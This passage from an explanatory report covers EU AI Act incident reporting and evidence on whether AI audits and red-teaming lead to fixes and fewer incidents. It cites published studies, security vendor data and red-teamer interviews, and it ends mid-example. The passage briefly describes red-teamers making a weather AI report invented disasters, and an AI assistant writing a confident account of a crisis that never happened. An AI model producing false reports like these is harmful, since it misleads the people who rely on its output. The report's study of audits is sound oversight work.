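Under Chapter IX of the Act, the provider must set up and document a *post-market monitoring system*, a way of collecting and reviewing experience with the product after sale. The system should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and it should show when the provider needs to correct the product or prevent a problem. For the hiring assistant, the vendor might collect complaints and compare selection rates across its customers. A single employer may have too few applicants who mention parental leave to notice a pattern, but one might be visible in the combined figures from 30 employers. The employers would have to agree to share those figures, because the vendor cannot see whom they interview.

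The provider must describe all this in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a compulsory template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of hiring systems three months before their main duties begin, so they would be wise to start their plans before the guidance arrives.

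### Reporting serious incidents

An *incident* is an event in use in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The Act requires reports only of *serious incidents*, in which the harm has happened: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. It must in any case meet these limits:

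| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement of EU law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware of the incident |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A death must be reported immediately, even if a causal link is only suspected. The reporting period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so an employer that waits a week before telling the vendor may use up half of the vendor's time. A provider that does not yet know everything may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

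Most reports go to the authority of the country where the incident happened, which has seven days to take appropriate measures. The Omnibus makes an exception for some systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Those providers report to the European Commission's AI Office. The hiring vendor rents its model from another company, so it would report to the national authority.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But during the investigation, it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The vendor can meet both this requirement and the duty to correct the system immediately by switching the assistant off, saving an exact copy of the version that failed, and telling the authority what it plans to change before changing it.

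Article 20 will apply together with the other high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 for hiring systems. The Omnibus left the start date for monitoring and incident reports at 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that the reporting duties have nothing to apply to until those rules start.

The parental-leave finding would not be a serious incident if it concerned only invented CVs. It might well be one if the employer then searched its records and found that the assistant had pushed real applicants out of the top tenth because of parental leave. The European Commission has published draft guidance on serious incidents and a form for reporting them. A&O Shearman, a law firm, gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of an incident lenders would have to report, and a discriminatory ranking of job applicants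 is hard to distinguish from that. If the finding were a serious incident in 2028, the vendor would have 15 days to report it, and the employer could not use the assistant in the meantime.

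## Checking whether companies act on findings

A company can write all of these steps into its procedures and still not fix the problems found. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard University's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined how developers of the most capable models respond when outsiders find a problem. They found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

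### How the researchers counted

The Belfer Center team began with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The team extracted 1,120 distinct findings, then kept the 211 that were adverse, came from actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

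Using the developers' own frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant. It also limits which findings are counted, because those frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks. For example, a finding that a model scores job applicants lower for taking parental leave might not have been counted.

A response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A blog post that only thanked the testers and promised to keep improving would presumably not count. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk. This is a matter of judgement, so another team might classify some borderline cases differently.

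The 86% therefore measures what companies have made public, and they may have done more. A developer might fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or include the fix in its next model without mentioning who found the problem. The public record is compatible with developers having quietly fixed half of the 154, which would mean they acted on 57% of the significant findings, or none of them, which would mean 14%.

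The sample may also lean towards unfixed problems, because outside testers sometimes report to a developer before a launch, and a flaw the developer removes in time may never appear in a published report. On the other hand, a count of announced safeguards would include any that don't work. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently and in ways that outsiders can verify.

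Governments put little pressure on the developers. The researchers found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. The researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and then recommended formal arrangements for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up.

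Outsiders would learn even less about an ordinary employer, because its findings rarely become public. But its board can repeat the count with internal records, where a missing response is much more informative. If the file on the parental-leave finding records no fix, either nobody made one or nobody wrote it down, and the board should find out which.

### Companies that improved after a public audit

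The Gender Shades audit of face-analysis software had a more encouraging outcome. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. They used photographs of members of parliament, with a much more even mix of skin tones and sexes than the usual collections. In May 2017 all three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates as high as 35%.

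In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. The companies had about seven weeks to react before the *New York Times* reported the results, with names, in February 2018.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, describe a repeat of the test in August 2018, with two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. By then all three named companies had released new versions:

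| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between groups, 2017 | Gap between groups, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
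| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 31.4% for Amazon's product and 22.5% for Kairos's, while both had an error rate of zero for lighter-skinned men. At the named companies, error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

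This comparison can't prove that the audit caused the improvement, because the named companies might have released better versions anyway. Nobody had run the test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. The companies also weren't chosen at random. The researchers added Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the audit, and Amazon because police were using its product.

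Other details suggest that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group it had singled out. Lighter-skinned men gained almost nothing, but they had little room to improve. Kairos also knew about the audit, and if that led it to improve its product, the difference between named and unnamed companies understates the audit's effect. The audit very likely had some effect, but these figures don't show how large it was.

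IBM may have been reacting to a private warning with a publication date attached, rather than to the publicity itself. It released a new version in only 66 days, compared with 189 for Microsoft and 190 for Megvii, and Buolamwini could present IBM's updated results when the original paper came out. An employer can do something similar with little effort by telling its vendor when it will share a finding with other customers.

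IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% when they repeated the original. IBM had included only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

A company's silence is weak evidence of inaction. Megvii, for example, reduced its gap by more than any other company, yet it seemed the least responsive to the audit, at least in the English-language sources the researchers searched. Under the Belfer Center definition, its improvement might well have counted as no response. The researchers found the improvement only because they ran the test again.

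### What happened to face analysis later

*Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, found the same pattern in a different set of companies. Amazon and Microsoft had both released new versions in response to public audits of how their products classified gender. Clarifai, whose product nobody had publicly audited for this task, had notably larger gaps between groups.

A company that closed its accuracy gap in guessing gender could still have a large one in checking whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, NIST found far more false matches for Asian and African American faces in software that does this second task. *Two-Face* (2021) cites follow-up audits of commercial face recognition in which disparities persisted after the first audit and results varied from one date to another, so one good retest doesn't show that an improvement will last.

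IBM created a new problem when it tried to fix its software to work for a wider range of people. The company assembled a collection of face photographs from the website Flickr without giving the site's users a chance to agree to this use.

In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said police could not use its product until a federal law regulated the technology. The widespread protests for racial equality that preceded these announcements probably explain their timing better than Gender Shades does, though campaigners and politicians had been citing the paper.

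Hiring vendors face less pressure of this kind. Anyone could buy access to the face-analysis products and run the same photographs through all of them, and a newspaper could explain the result in a sentence. Few outsiders can submit CVs to a hiring assistant and see the scores, but its customers can. If several employers ran the same 200 pairs of CVs through competing products every year and published the results by name, vendors would face pressure close to what Gender Shades created.

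New York's bias law also relies on publicity, but it makes employers publish their results separately and doesn't require them to correct a biased tool. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) concludes from interviews with auditors and other experts that the law failed to curb unfair hiring practices, though some auditors reported that it had led companies to adopt wider checks on their AI.

### How many flaws companies fix, according to a security vendor

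Cobalt, a security vendor, sells penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack a customer's systems, and publishes data on how often ordinary companies fix the flaws. The data cover only flaws found by Cobalt's own tests. *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports that companies fixed 38.4% of high-risk flaws in AI applications, the lowest rate for any type of system, compared with 77.3% in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

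The fix rate for AI applications has risen by 17 percentage points in a year. For the previous year, Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* gives a rate of 21% for serious flaws in applications built on language models, compared with 69% for serious flaws in all kinds of system. Cobalt's press release for that year's report, *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), gives the same 21% for flaws in generative AI applications, but doesn't limit it to serious ones. It is therefore important to check what such percentages count before comparing them.

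Findings in AI applications were also more likely to be high-risk. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that 32% of them were high-risk, compared with 12% of findings across all Cobalt's tests. About 20 of every 100 findings in AI applications were therefore both high-risk and unfixed.

The vendor Cobalt reports that the typical time to fix a high-risk AI flaw rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026. (Its pages disagree on whether the 19 days is a mean or a median.) Cobalt presents the increase as a sign of progress, which is plausible because the measure covers only fixed flaws. For example, customers might fix only the 21 easiest flaws in every 100 one year. If they fix those just as quickly the next year, and also fix 17 harder ones that take two or three months each, the typical time rises even though nobody has become slower.

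The average time to fix can mislead a board that sees no other measure, because a company can keep the average low by never fixing the difficult findings. A half-life, normally the time until half of all findings are fixed, is harder to lower this way. For high-risk findings of every kind, Cobalt reports a half-life of 10 days for the best-performing teams and 249 days for the worst. Only 38% of high-risk findings in AI applications had been fixed, so they had not yet reached the halfway point.

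These numbers may be misleading. The vendor sells testing programmes and benefits when companies worry about untested AI. It reports that companies with a planned testing programme fixed 45% of critical findings in under three days, compared with 10% for companies that test mainly for compliance, but companies that plan their testing may simply have more engineers. A customer that fixed a flaw without telling the vendor might appear in the data as having done nothing. Companies that pay for penetration tests also probably take security more seriously than those that don't, so other companies could be fixing a smaller share of their flaws.

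The figures cover security flaws and don't directly measure how many employers fix a biased ranking. Part of the explanation for the low rate may still apply to both. A company can usually repair its own API, but it can't retrain a language model it rents, and may have to wait for a vendor that is itself waiting for the model's developer.

### Why findings stall

Ren and colleagues' 17 interviews in China suggest other reasons. Eleven participants described red-teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. At that stage, acting on a serious finding can mean rebuilding something the company has already paid for and postponing the launch.

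One participant, who worked for an outside red-teaming firm, had tested weather-forecasting software. The team got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and made it produce invented weather disasters. Managers first thought the invented disasters might make good social-media promotion, but later they became furious and ordered the team to stop. The weakness was in the system's basic design, and the engineers defending the system could not fix it.

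Another participant recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the "blue team" of defenders win to avoid a lot of trouble later. Red teams were often in a poor position to refuse. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Such pressure can make a company's fix rate look better, because flaws that testers have stopped looking for are never recorded as needing a fix. The hiring assistant's vendor, for example, could fix every recorded finding on time after persuading the red team not to test its instructions to the language model.

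Regulation also narrowed some of the testing. One participant tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond it. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would not be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out. A company with this attitude will fix the problems the regulator checks for and may leave other serious problems unfixed.

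Some red-teamers also had orders not to try old attacks. A manager told one team to use its imagination, reasoning that the engineers would already have fixed any working attack documented online. That may have been true, but confirming it would have required retesting those attacks.

In a more encouraging account, the company arranged for a counsellor to see users who showed signs of distress while testing a psychological therapy system. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make and a critic is less likely to seem like an obstacle. The hiring vendor could have deleted its sentence about "continuous experience" in a minute while writing the instructions, but making the same change after the launch means repeating the January tests.

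The interviews show that this kind of pressure exists, but not how common it is. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and then through those participants' contacts, so some may have known each other and shared the same complaints. The participants' average age was 26, only two were women, and five were university researchers. Junior testers can describe what a manager told them but may never learn what the company did with their report. The researchers did not compare the testers' accounts with company records. The keyword lists reflect Chinese rules on online content, which have no close equivalent in hiring law elsewhere.

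Even so, several participants worked on products such as school software or an app for virtually trying on clothes and make-up. Their employers had launch dates and small test teams, as a vendor of hiring software might, so their accounts are more relevant to ordinary companies than most evidence from the leading AI developers.

### Signs that a fix exists only on paper

Suppose the employer's board learns at the end of 2027 that staff have closed 18 of the year's 20 findings about the hiring assistant, or 90%. Internal audit then looks up how they closed each one:

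| Reason for closing the finding | Number |
|---|---|
| The fix passed a retest on new cases | 7 |
| The vendor reported a fix, but nobody retested it | 5 |
| The fix passed a retest on the original cases only | 3 |
| Somebody lowered the severity rating, and staff then closed the finding | 2 |
| A manager accepted the risk, with no end date | 1 |

The board has good evidence for seven fixes out of 20, or 35%. Some of the other 11 closures may be sound, but the board can't tell from the records.

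*Closure without a retest* is the easiest sign to spot. Each closed finding should have a date for the fix, a later date for the retest, and a log of the new cases. Internal audit can also pick five closed findings at random and have somebody outside the project rerun the tests. If six of the 18 fixes did not work, the sample would include at least one of them about 91% of the time. A regulator with few staff can do the same, much as the New York State Comptroller did when rechecking bias audits that the city had already reviewed.

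*Repeat findings* are harder to recognise because they often return under another name. One year's finding might concern parental leave, the next year's a gap for illness, and the third year's a gap after redundancy. If all three come from the same sentence in the vendor's instructions, the company has treated one cause as three problems. The board should therefore ask for a list of findings grouped by cause. A repeat can have an innocent explanation, such as a new language model bringing back an old fault, but someone should have caught that fault when the model changed. A year without repeats is reassuring only if the testers reran the old cases.

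When testers lower a severity rating after a discussion, they may be correcting a mistake or doing someone a favour. A lower rating could be reasonable if they learn that 200 applicants a year mention parental leave rather than 2,000. It probably isn't if all that has happened is a meeting with the head of recruitment a week before the deadline. The board should see both ratings, who asked for the change and what evidence they gave. A regulator can request earlier versions of the list, since the final version may contain only the lower rating. Counting how many ratings rose and fell over the year is also useful. If 12 fell and none rose, the testers may tend to overrate problems, or managers may routinely argue for lower ratings.

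A risk acceptance without an end date makes a temporary exception permanent, and repeated renewals can do the same. The board should look at how long each problem has been open, including the time before the latest signature. It should also check whether the person who signed still works at the company and whether the promised safeguard is still in use. For example, recruiters who agreed in January to read applications down to 150th place may have gone back to stopping at 100th by June.

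The board should also add up the accepted risks. An exception that affects 13 applicants a year may look tolerable by itself, but six such exceptions could affect 78, and a manager who signed only one of them would not have seen that total.

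## Judging whether regular audits reduce incidents

An employer that fixes every finding and retests every fix may still not know whether its audits prevent harm. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study comparing later incident rates at companies that audit or red-team their AI systems with those at companies that don't. *Actionable Auditing* came fairly close, but it measured errors on test photographs rather than harm to people. The evidence on AI consists of one detailed case study, some surveys about other outcomes, and a collection of incidents with no comparison group. Research on factory and workplace inspections provides much stronger evidence, but it concerns machines and chimney emissions rather than AI.

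### One system with a complete record

The most direct evidence comes from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026). Wu runs a personal assistant built on language models, which carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's phone. An automatic audit runs 827 checks on it every day. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed without raising a usable alarm. In one, error messages got into the notes a model was summarising, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that never happened.

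Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and asked whether the audit, as it stood beforehand, could have caught each one. It could not have fully caught any of them, though it might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu added new checks after each incident and judged that these would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

The zero doesn't show that the audit prevented nothing, because a prevented problem would not be on the list of incidents. Wu, who owns the system, classified the incidents with Claude's help and without an independent reviewer. Still, the pattern fits the idea that an audit tends to catch only the faults its criteria cover. Adding parental leave to the criteria in 2027 would probably help the employer's auditors catch that fault if it returned in 2028, but they might miss a new fault introduced by the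 next language model.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. Wu also discovered that 67 of the checks had been running no code for months while reporting a pass each time. Wu found this only after breaking something on purpose to see whether a new check would detect it.

### Surveys about value and fines

Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) reports a survey of 360 people at organisations with at least 250 employees. Organisations that regularly audited and assessed their AI systems were over three times as likely to get high value from generative AI as those that did not.

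A system can be valuable without being safe. The hiring assistant saves recruiters about 1,800 hours a year, and it would save just as many if it ranked parents unfairly. In the same survey, organisations that could extend generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times as likely to report high value, but with a wider rollout, errors can also affect more people.

The survey cannot establish that audits create value either. The companies that audit differ from the rest in other ways, a problem called *selection*. For example, a company with plenty of money and skilled staff can afford both good audits and good AI. Low value could also lead to fewer audits, since a company that has abandoned a disappointing AI project has nothing left to audit. Respondents also described their own organisations, so an enthusiastic manager might overstate both the audits and the value. Gartner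 sells advice on AI governance, so it could benefit from a finding that audits create value.

Enhesa, a company that sells regulatory information, ran a 2026 survey on AI tools that advise companies on regulations. The survey measured regulatory fines, an outcome closer to harm. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Links Unverified AI Guidance to Higher Regulatory Fines* (2026) reports that 37% of compliance teams that never verified the tools' advice had received a fine, compared with 13% of teams that verified it. The respondents were 273 senior decision-makers at multinational companies with 5,000 or more employees, according to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026).

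Reading the advice before acting on it would plausibly prevent some fines, but another result from the same survey suggests that other factors also contribute to the gap in fines. Of the teams that had entered sensitive material into personal AI tools, 82% reported at least one bad outcome from wrong or unverified AI output, against 9% of the others. Entering confidential material into a personal tool doesn't make a regulatory filing incorrect, so the likelier explanation is that some teams are careless in general, or that some respondents are more willing to admit to problems of every kind. Either could also widen the gap in fines.

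The wording is also a problem because the survey counted outcomes tied to output that was "wrong or unverified", so a team that verifies everything has fewer ways to be counted. Checking each piece of advice is also closer to a recruiter reading a CV than to an audit of the hiring assistant.

Selection can also make checks look harmful. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a short account of research on US workplace inspections, notes that inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces may therefore have more injuries than others even if the inspections help. The same would happen with AI if companies called in auditors after a scandal. Without knowing which companies chose to audit and why, a researcher cannot tell whether selection makes audits look better or worse than they are.

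### Counting cases in an incident database

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, selected 480 cases from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They searched the reports automatically for signs that someone had carried out duties such as those in the EU AI Act. In 77.1% of cases, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires after a system is sold.

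Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents studied. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that journalists, users and other outsiders found.

The gap is partly circular because the researchers used keywords and the way the incident came to light to decide whether a company had monitored its system. A company that finds its own incident has, almost by definition, done some monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with internal monitoring may also be better run in general, and that the database probably misses incidents that companies detect and fix before anyone outside hears of them.

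Missing records affect the other figures. A newspaper article about rejected applicants would rarely mention whether the vendor compared selection rates every month, so the search would find no evidence of these comparisons even if the vendor made them. A missing record also does not amount to a breach of EU law, because many of the incidents happened before the AI Act existed and its duties for high-risk systems have not started yet.

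A more basic limitation is that the database includes only systems that had incidents, and nobody knows how many audited and unaudited systems are in use, so their incident rates can't be compared. Suppose 100 of the 480 incidents involved audited systems and 380 involved unaudited ones. If companies were using 1,000 audited systems and 10,000 unaudited ones, the incident rates would be 10% and 3.8%, and audits would look harmful. If they were using 10,000 audited systems and 1,000 unaudited ones, the rates would be 1% and 38%, and audits would look very effective.

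### Workplace inspections in the United States

The effect of inspections has been easier to measure in workplace safety, because American inspectors have chosen some of their visits at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries (95% interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries was 26% lower (95% interval 8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

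A US Department of Labor review under the same title rates the causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had randomly selected workplaces, so they built a comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and other features. Before the inspections, though, the two groups had similar injury levels and trends.

The injury figures come from workers' compensation claims, so they might have fallen because employers discouraged workers from claiming after an inspection. If so, minor claims would probably have disappeared first, raising the average cost of the rest. Instead, the average cost seems to have fallen by almost a fifth, because total cost dropped by a larger percentage than the number of injuries. This inference is rough because the confidence intervals are wide, but it suggests that safety really improved.

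The same researchers then studied a federal programme that kept proper records of its lottery and covered 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not chosen. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Inspectors never visited about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited about a quarter of the others, which made the two groups more alike.

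The published version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Arnold Ventures gives a figure of only 0.8, but it covers a shorter period and doesn't adjust for later visits to the comparison group, which may explain much of the difference.

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below a cut-off in past injury rates, because the federal programme concentrated on those above it. They estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injury cases per 100 full-time workers. In the 2019 version, they found the effect clearest in manufacturing and harder to see in health services.

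Studies with different methods found effects in the same direction, which is fairly convincing. Inspections in dangerous workplaces probably prevent injuries, though perhaps fewer than one in ten.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

More inspections don't always help. The 2013 experiment in Gujarat had changed how factories' auditors were chosen and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) tested a simpler idea there, having the state regulator visit more often. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The researchers randomly chose some of the plants and roughly doubled their inspections.

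Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that the plants selected in the trial were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the selected plants complied only slightly more than before.

The extra inspections seem to have gone to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so they mostly reached ordinary polluters, while the regulator largely reserved its costly penalties for extreme ones. Using a statistical model, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose to make cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

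A company can repeat this mistake by auditing all its AI systems twice as often and telling the board how many audits it has completed. Audits and findings would increase, as citations did in Gujarat, whether or not anyone was safer.

### Hospital accreditation and Cyber Essentials

Hospital accreditation, like ISO/IEC 42001 certification, involves an outside body checking an organisation against a set of standards. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of the research, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five did not, and none found overall harm.

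The tally is encouraging, but it counts weak and strong studies equally. Several studies compared hospitals that met most of the standards with hospitals that met fewer, and good management may explain both higher compliance and fewer deaths. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, a Danish study of this type, found fewer deaths within 30 days at hospitals with high compliance but no difference in emergency readmissions.

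In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals gained accreditation. But treatment for both tends to improve over time, so deaths might have fallen anyway. The more useful result is that hospitals that met the criteria for patient care had lower death rates than those that didn't, though better management could also explain this difference.

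Which body does the checking may matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals under two American accreditors on 24 measures and found a significant difference in only one, deaths from heart failure. With 24 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. All these hospitals had accreditation, so the study cannot show whether accreditation itself helps. It also matters who did the research. In *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), most of the researchers worked for the accreditor whose effect they were studying.

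Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has basic protections against hackers, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. In 2024 the UK government said that organisations with these protections made 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The protections probably explain some of the difference, because the scheme's criteria are specific and block common attacks. But if they explained all of it, their effect would be about ten times that of a workplace inspection, which is hard to believe. Organisations that apply for a certificate may already take security more seriously. Many small ones also receive insurance with the certificate, which adds policyholders who might never have bought cover and may not think to claim.

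### What seems to make inspections work

The number of visits matters less than what they lead to. American inspectors visited dangerous workplaces, looked for hazards that the employer could remove, and could impose fines. In Gujarat, the extra visits mostly reached plants that were unlikely to be penalized. The 2013 experiment, also in Gujarat, cut pollution by giving the regulator more accurate reports, which suggests that better information can achieve more than extra visits. However, these schemes differed in many other ways, and no study has changed one feature at a time.

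Johnson and colleagues estimate that the US agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting those with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well. This supports spending most of the employer's audit budget on the hiring assistant.

The results may not carry over to AI, partly because injured workers can claim compensation, while applicants seldom notice a wrong ranking. A study of AI audits may therefore have no equivalent of the compensation records. A factory owner can also fit a guard to a saw the same day, whereas the employer has to wait for its vendor to fix a problem. That fix may not last as long as the guard, because the vendor may replace the language model twice within a year. Auditors hired by a company also cannot fine it.

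AI audits could prevent more harm per visit than workplace inspections do, if auditors find faults that affect many customers and vendors fix them for every customer. A vendor that corrects one sentence in its AI system's instructions can protect job applicants at 30 employers at once, while a guard fitted to a saw protects the workers at that saw.

### Why recorded incidents can rise when harm falls

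Audits change how many incidents a company notices as well as how many happen. Suppose a company's AI systems cause 100 incidents a year and staff notice half of them, so the records contain 50. The company starts regular audits, which prevent 30% of the incidents. But the auditors also improve complaint forms and logs, so staff now notice 80% of the rest:

| | Before audits | After audits | Change |
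|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 70 | −30% |
| Share that staff notice | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 56 | +12% |

With this reduction in harm, the number of recorded incidents still rises if staff notice more than about 71% of the incidents that occur. A board that saw only the records might conclude that the audits were making things worse and cancel them.

The opposite mistake, crediting audits that prevent nothing, is more dangerous. If 100 incidents occur both before and after audits begin, but managers make it awkward to report problems, the share that staff report might drop from 50% to 35%. Recorded incidents would then fall by 30%, from 50 to 35.

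The company can correct for this by measuring detection separately. For instance, someone could add faulty rankings to the monthly review samples and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch half before the audits and 80% afterwards, dividing the recorded incidents by those shares gives the true figures of 100 and 70. A precise estimate would require many planted cases. If reviewers catch ten of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The company also can't learn much from planted cases about incidents that reach it by other routes, such as complaints.

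### How many systems a study would need

Serious incidents are rare, so chance can easily hide the effect of audits. Suppose unaudited systems have 0.20 incidents each per year, or one every five years, and audits reduce this to 0.14. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*) with a test that would give a false alarm only 5% of the time. If incidents occur independently, a standard approximation for comparing counts goes as follows:

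- The square roots of 0.20 and 0.14 are 0.4472 and 0.3742. The square of the difference is about 0.00534.
- The values of the bell curve for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum, squared, is 7.84, and the formula uses half of this, 3.92.
- Dividing 3.92 by 0.00534 gives about 735.

The researcher needs about 735 *system-years* in each group, for example 735 audited and 735 unaudited systems over one year. The audited group would have about 103 incidents and the unaudited group about 147. A company with ten high-risk systems that audited five of them would need 147 years to collect that much data.

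A 30% reduction may also be optimistic. If AI audits reduced incidents by 9%, the same percentage by which each inspection reduced serious injuries in the federal study, the researcher would need about 9,200 system-years in each group. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that evaluation periods may be longer than consultants and auditors need, given the incident data now available.

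At these rates, a year without incidents is also limited evidence that audits work. A single system that averages 0.20 incidents a year has an 82% chance of having none in a given year. The employer could stop auditing the hiring assistant and would most likely still see no incident in the following year.

### What one company can measure

The employer can measure the failures that lead to incidents, because these are much more common than the incidents themselves. Suppose 6% of the CVs that mention parental leave fall by more than ten places. Detecting a 30% reduction, to 4.2%, takes about 2,300 pairs of invented CVs before the audit and another 2,300 new pairs after the fixes. Software could submit these in a day if the vendor allowed it. A lower failure rate in the tests should mean less harm in practice, provided the invented CVs resemble real ones and recruiters have not changed how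 they use the list.

The employer can also record who discovered each incident and how long it had been going on. In Wu's system, failures remained hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. If the audits help, the employer's staff should find a larger share of the faults themselves, and sooner. That share could also rise because applicants have given up complaining, so the employer should check the number of complaints too.

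Random checks can show whether safeguards still work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking that people still understand research that AI has done for them. It calculates that if a quarter of all cases would fail a check, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The employer could pick 17 job adverts each quarter and check whether recruiters read down to 150th place. If recruiters stopped early on only 5% of lists, though, the 17 checks would have just a 58% chance of finding such a list.

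The employer should start all of these measurements several months before the first audit to have a baseline for the later results. Even then, it cannot separate the effect of the audits from the effect of a better language model introduced in the same year. An employer with several offices could start auditing its own procedures at a different time in each office, in random order, and check whether each office improves after its audits begin.

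### A trial across many companies

To compare numbers of incidents, a trial would have to include many companies. A regulator could organise one without denying any company an audit by starting the audits in stages, in random order. This approach would be easiest to defend if the regulator could not audit every company at once.

The unit in the lottery should be the product rather than the employer. If one employer's audit led the vendor to correct its instructions for every customer, employers still waiting for their audits would benefit too, and the comparison would understate the effect. Suppose 88 hiring products take part, with ten employers using each, and the regulator divides the products at random into four groups of 22:

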